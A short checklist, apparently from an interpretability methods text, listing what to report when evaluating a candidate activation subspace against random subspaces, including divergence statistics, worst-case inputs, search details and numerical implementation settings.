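- the mean, upper percentiles, maximum and number of inputs over the limit, with confidence intervals, for both the candidate and random subspaces of the same rank;
- the method for choosing parts, the number tested, the length of any adversarial search, and the worst result;
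- the worst inputs, or enough of them to show what they have in common;
- the number format, attention code, batch size and caching, together with the divergence after putting the original activation back.
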